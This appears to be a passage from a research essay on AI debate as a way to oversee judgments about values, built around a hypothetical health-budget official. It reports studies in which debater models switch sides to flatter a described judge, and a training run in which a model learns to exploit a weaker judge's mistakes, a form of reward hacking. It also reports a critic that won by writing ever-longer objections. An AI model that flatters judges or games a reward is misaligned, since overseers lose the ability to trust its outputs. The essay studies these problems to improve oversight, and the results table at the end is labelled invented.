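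The arguments that correct factual mistakes must also work for values. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that presenting conflicting evidence was by far the most common strategy in its debates, and that debaters rarely told stories or appealed to empathy. Once the official accepts every figure in the health budget, the debaters may have no more evidence to present and would then have to argue in some other way.

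Finally, the debate must not change what the judge would endorse on reflection. Whether a claim about face masks is true doesn't depend on what the judge cares about, so an experiment with an answer key can't detect such a change.

### Debates about moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective questions. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four language models each question five times. They took a model's most common answer as its position. They dropped every question on which any model answered inconsistently when the wording changed, which left 145.

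Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to conflict with the model's own position. In one example, a model that put doing one's duty ahead of retribution learned that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models frequently abandoned their own position for the side that suited the judge, but they rarely did so when they had no description.

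The real judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. It never played the characters the debaters had read about, and no humans judged. So the experiment shows which side models choose after reading about a certain kind of judge, but not how such a judge would have voted.

Carro and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, but under the endorsement target it isn't necessarily a fault. The model has picked the right side for the vindictive judge if that judge would still favour retribution after ideal reflection, and is flattering them if they would give it up. The model makes the same choice in both cases, so the choice alone doesn't show whether it is flattery.

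All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own positions. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possibility is that the judge, itself a language model, tended to hold the same positions as the debaters. Its verdicts were stable. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different debaters and both orders of the arguments, and on average 84.5% favoured the same side. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what, and it tended to rate those a model made against its own position as clearer and more relevant. So it's doubtful that the models were more persuasive because they argued better for their own positions.

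Speaking order also affected who won. In some debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's statement in each round before replying. The four models formed six pairings, with 290 verdicts per pairing, and in five pairings the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. We can tell this is a problem without an answer key, because the right answer to a moral question can't depend on who spoke last.

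### Judges who already have an opinion

Two experiments tested human judges who had opinions before the debate, though the questions were factual. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and a session took about 11 minutes.

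*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of statements about ten less familiar topics, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. It analysed 507 human decisions across five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged only one session. Participants first gave their general belief about the topic, then answered the specific question before and after the session.

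The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Science topics, correct general belief | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
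| Science topics, correct general belief | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Science topics, mistaken general belief | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Science topics, mistaken general belief | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges scored 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy, a gap of 15.2 points. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made those judges worse. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

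In the science experiment, accuracy across all 92 debate judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). Among the 80 consultancy judges, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. This is encouraging for debate, but the debate judges started lower, so they had more room to improve. Even after the debate, only 53 of the 92 were right, compared with about 46 expected from guessing.

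The main advantage of debate over consultancy seems to be that fewer judges give up a correct answer. The published percentages imply that only 4 of the 38 debate judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer about equally often under both protocols, 19 of 54 after debate and 16 of 39 after consultancy.

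Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for a false one. But the two protocols did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected a wrong answer, at any level of initial confidence.

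Without the answer key, the science experiment would show that 25% of judges changed their answer after debate and 42.5% did after consultancy. We couldn't tell whether debate had helped judges keep correct answers or made them stubborn. Average confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in debate (from 58 to 68), so anyone who used the judges' confidence to measure success would have picked consultancy, the worse protocol.

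After debate, mainstream and sceptical judges were right about equally often, at 71.1% and 69.0%, but this doesn't show that they agreed. If each group gave one verdict on each claim, they could have agreed on anywhere from 40% to 98% of claims, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Similarly, two groups of officials with equally good factual judgement could disagree about most budgets.

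Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that matched their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for the people. That is an improvement if the target is truth, but AI judges with personas gave the same verdict as the matching person in only 66% of debates. A city that replaced its official with such a model would get more accurate fact-checking, but the model's verdicts might reflect different values from the official's.

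*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* excluded subjective questions from its science experiment because a debate could change people's answers to them without improving their judgement. The researchers plan to study such questions separately. They also note that their factual questions were simple in structure and that no domain experts had checked the statements.

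### Panels and AI judges

After collecting the data for the same study, the researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, the confidence-weighted vote was right for only two more groups than the simple majority vote, so the study gives little reason to prefer either rule.

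In a separate condition, people judged a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Talking with two AI judges also made little difference.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of the study's AI judges. The researchers instructed some of them to hold a correct or mistaken belief about the topic. Among these, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude judges with a mistaken belief got worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, while those with a correct belief improved slightly. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The assigned beliefs imperfectly imitate human opinion, because the researchers told the models both to speak from a given perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough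 reasons.

In panels of three copies of Claude, judges tended to give in to the majority. Copies in the minority with a correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while mistaken copies in the minority adopted it 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more diverse panels, which had seven judges drawn from five models and given varied personas. On the health budget, pressure to conform and real convergence would both look like growing agreement.

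Agreement between the debaters is ambiguous in the same way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let AI advisers change sides and look for the exact point on which they disagreed. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. This method is useful on exam questions, but two advisers with similar training could agree about the budget because they share values that the official doesn't.

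### Whether training serves the judge or exploits them

In all the human experiments above, the debaters had not been trained on their judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debaters that do learn from a judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model that never saw the correct answers. When the weaker model judged solutions on its own, the rewards kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse, because the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

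Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers. But this worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's statements to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

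So debate can protect a judge or become another way to exploit one, depending on a detail of the rules. The researchers could tell which was happening because they had the correct answers. They point out that without them, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point. They list value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate. In training on the health budget, rising rewards could mean the debaters were getting better at finding what the official would endorse, or better at exploiting the official's weaknesses.

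### Substitutes for the ideal verdict

An experimenter who can't observe the ideal verdict has to compare debate with something easier to measure. One option is to have the same official spend a month after the debate reading the trial records, talking to patients and hearing objections, then answer again. This would expose errors from haste, tiredness and misleading use of the facts, but not a target shift or any mistake that the official still makes after a month.

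Longer study also acts as an answer key with errors in it. Suppose the debate matches the ideal verdict with probability d, the month of study matches it with probability s, and there are only two options. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

A = ds + (1 − d)(1 − s).

Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, debate leads the judge to the right one with probability d = 0.7, and a month of study does so with probability s = 0.8. If their errors are independent, the two verdicts agree 62% of the time, which makes debate look less accurate than it is. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement could be as high as 90%, which would make debate look much more accurate than it is. We can't observe s for value-laden questions. Researchers could check whether a month of study moves people towards the right answer on factual questions, although this wouldn't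 prove that it does the same for questions about values.

Researchers could also ask the official the same question again some weeks later, with no further study in between. This would detect verdicts that depended on a passing mood or the pressure of the session. Both experiments with human judges measured people's answers right after the session, so they don't show how long the gains lasted.

A retest needs a control group because people change their minds even without a debate. If 25% of debate judges change their answer after six weeks, and 20% of people who had no debate do too, only about five percentage points are due to the debate. A stable answer is weak evidence of a good one, because the official may remember what they said and want to be consistent, or the debate may have permanently changed their standards. An official who forgets a sound argument may also return to a worse answer,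 which would make the original answer look mistaken.

The easiest check to run is whether a judge reaches the same conclusion whichever side argues first. Experimenters can restart an AI judge and show it the same debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did. A person would remember the first hearing, so human experiments have to compare groups that hear the arguments in different orders. If half the judges in each group favour whatever they hear first and half favour whatever they hear last, the two groups' averages will be the same and the experiment will find no effect. A judge who ignores the debate also passes this check, because the order can't affect their conclusion.

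Researchers could also compare judges who get their information independently. Two officials might learn about the budget from separate teams of advisers and never speak to each other. If both choose the treatments, a single misleading adviser is unlikely to be the reason. This check can miss errors that the teams share, and disagreement on a value-laden question needn't mean that either official made an error. Researchers would learn more by picking officials who gave similar answers about deaths and minor relief before they heard from the advisers. Disagreement between them would then be stronger evidence that the advisers had influenced their choices. But two people can give the same answers for different reasons, so even these officials might have different ideal verdicts.

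Finally, the official could approve methods of persuasion in advance. To make an informed choice, they could first watch recordings of debates on other topics and learn how the judges' views in them had changed. Reviewers could then check the transcript for anything the official had ruled out. This could catch manipulation that the official would endorse afterwards, but it wouldn't show whether the verdict was right.

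### An experiment on the health budget

No single substitute separates verdict error, path dependence and target shift, but an experiment could combine several substitutes. An official either takes part in the debate or doesn't, so nobody can compare the results of that official's ideal reflection with and without it. But if researchers randomly assign many people to groups, the groups will start with similar values, and a group that doesn't debate can show where people like these end up without the debate.

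Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 people and ask each of them to act as the city official. The experiment has five steps:

1. Everyone says how many seasons of allergy relief would be worth one life, whether any number could be, and which methods of persuasion they would accept.
2. A third of the participants read a plain summary of the facts and arguments. Another third judge a debate in which Alice is the stronger persuader, and the rest judge one in which Bob is.
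3. Within each third, half the participants meet the case for the treatments first and half meet the case for the relief first. Everyone then chooses an option.
4. Everyone spends two weeks on the same course of study, with trial records, patients' accounts and the best objections to both options, and then chooses again.
5. Three months later, everyone answers the questions from the first step again and makes a final choice.

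The researchers could make one debater stronger by writing a dozen drafts for each of its statements and using the one that a model predicts will be most persuasive. Both debaters must stick to the facts in the summary. Alice should have the advantage in one version and Bob in the other, because two equally strong debaters might shift people in opposite directions, and those shifts would cancel out in the average.

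The table gives invented results for three simple cases. Each cell shows two percentages: those who fund the treatments right after the session, and those who fund them after the two weeks of study. The debate columns combine both orders.

| What the debate or order does | Summary, treatments first | Summary, relief first | Stronger Alice | Stronger Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict error only | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 72 → 60 | 48 → 60 |
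| Path dependence only | 68 → 68 | 52 → 52 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Target shift only | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 72 → 70 | 48 → 50 |

In the first case, the stronger debater affects the immediate verdict, but the effect disappears with study. In the second, the order of the arguments has a lasting effect even on people who never saw a debate. In the third, the stronger debater has a lasting effect that the order of the arguments can't explain.

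Real experiments would probably show a mixture of effects. Target shift can occur only if the result of reflection depends on the starting point, so it may well appear together with path dependence. If Bob's advantage has the same lasting effect whichever case people see first, he is doing more than making a strong first impression.

After the two weeks, the researchers should also test what people believe about the facts. If the people who heard the stronger Bob still overestimate the number of allergy sufferers, the remaining difference may be a verdict error that the study failed to correct. If both debate groups know the same facts but now give different answers about how much relief is worth a life, a target shift is more likely. The researchers can then use the list of acceptable methods from the first step to help determine whether people changed through means they had agreed to.

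The experiment could detect only fairly large effects. With 400 people in each debate group, the margin of error on the difference between those groups would be about 7 percentage points. For the two summary groups, with 200 people each, it would be about 10 points. These margins assume that everyone finishes, and uneven dropout could bias the comparison. Because the results would describe groups, an official couldn't use them to determine whether a debate had moved their own target.

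Two weeks of study is far from ideal reflection, so a difference that would disappear after a year could look like a target shift. A very one-sided course could also hide a real shift by pushing everyone to the same answer. To test the course, the researchers could have two independent teams write versions of it and randomly assign people to one of them. If people's final answers depend on which team wrote their version, the course is steering those answers. The researchers could also ask everyone the factual question about five-year survival before and after the course. If two weeks with the trial records doesn't make people more accurate about survival, the researchers have little reason to treat people's final answers on the budget as a substitute for what they would conclude after ideal reflection.
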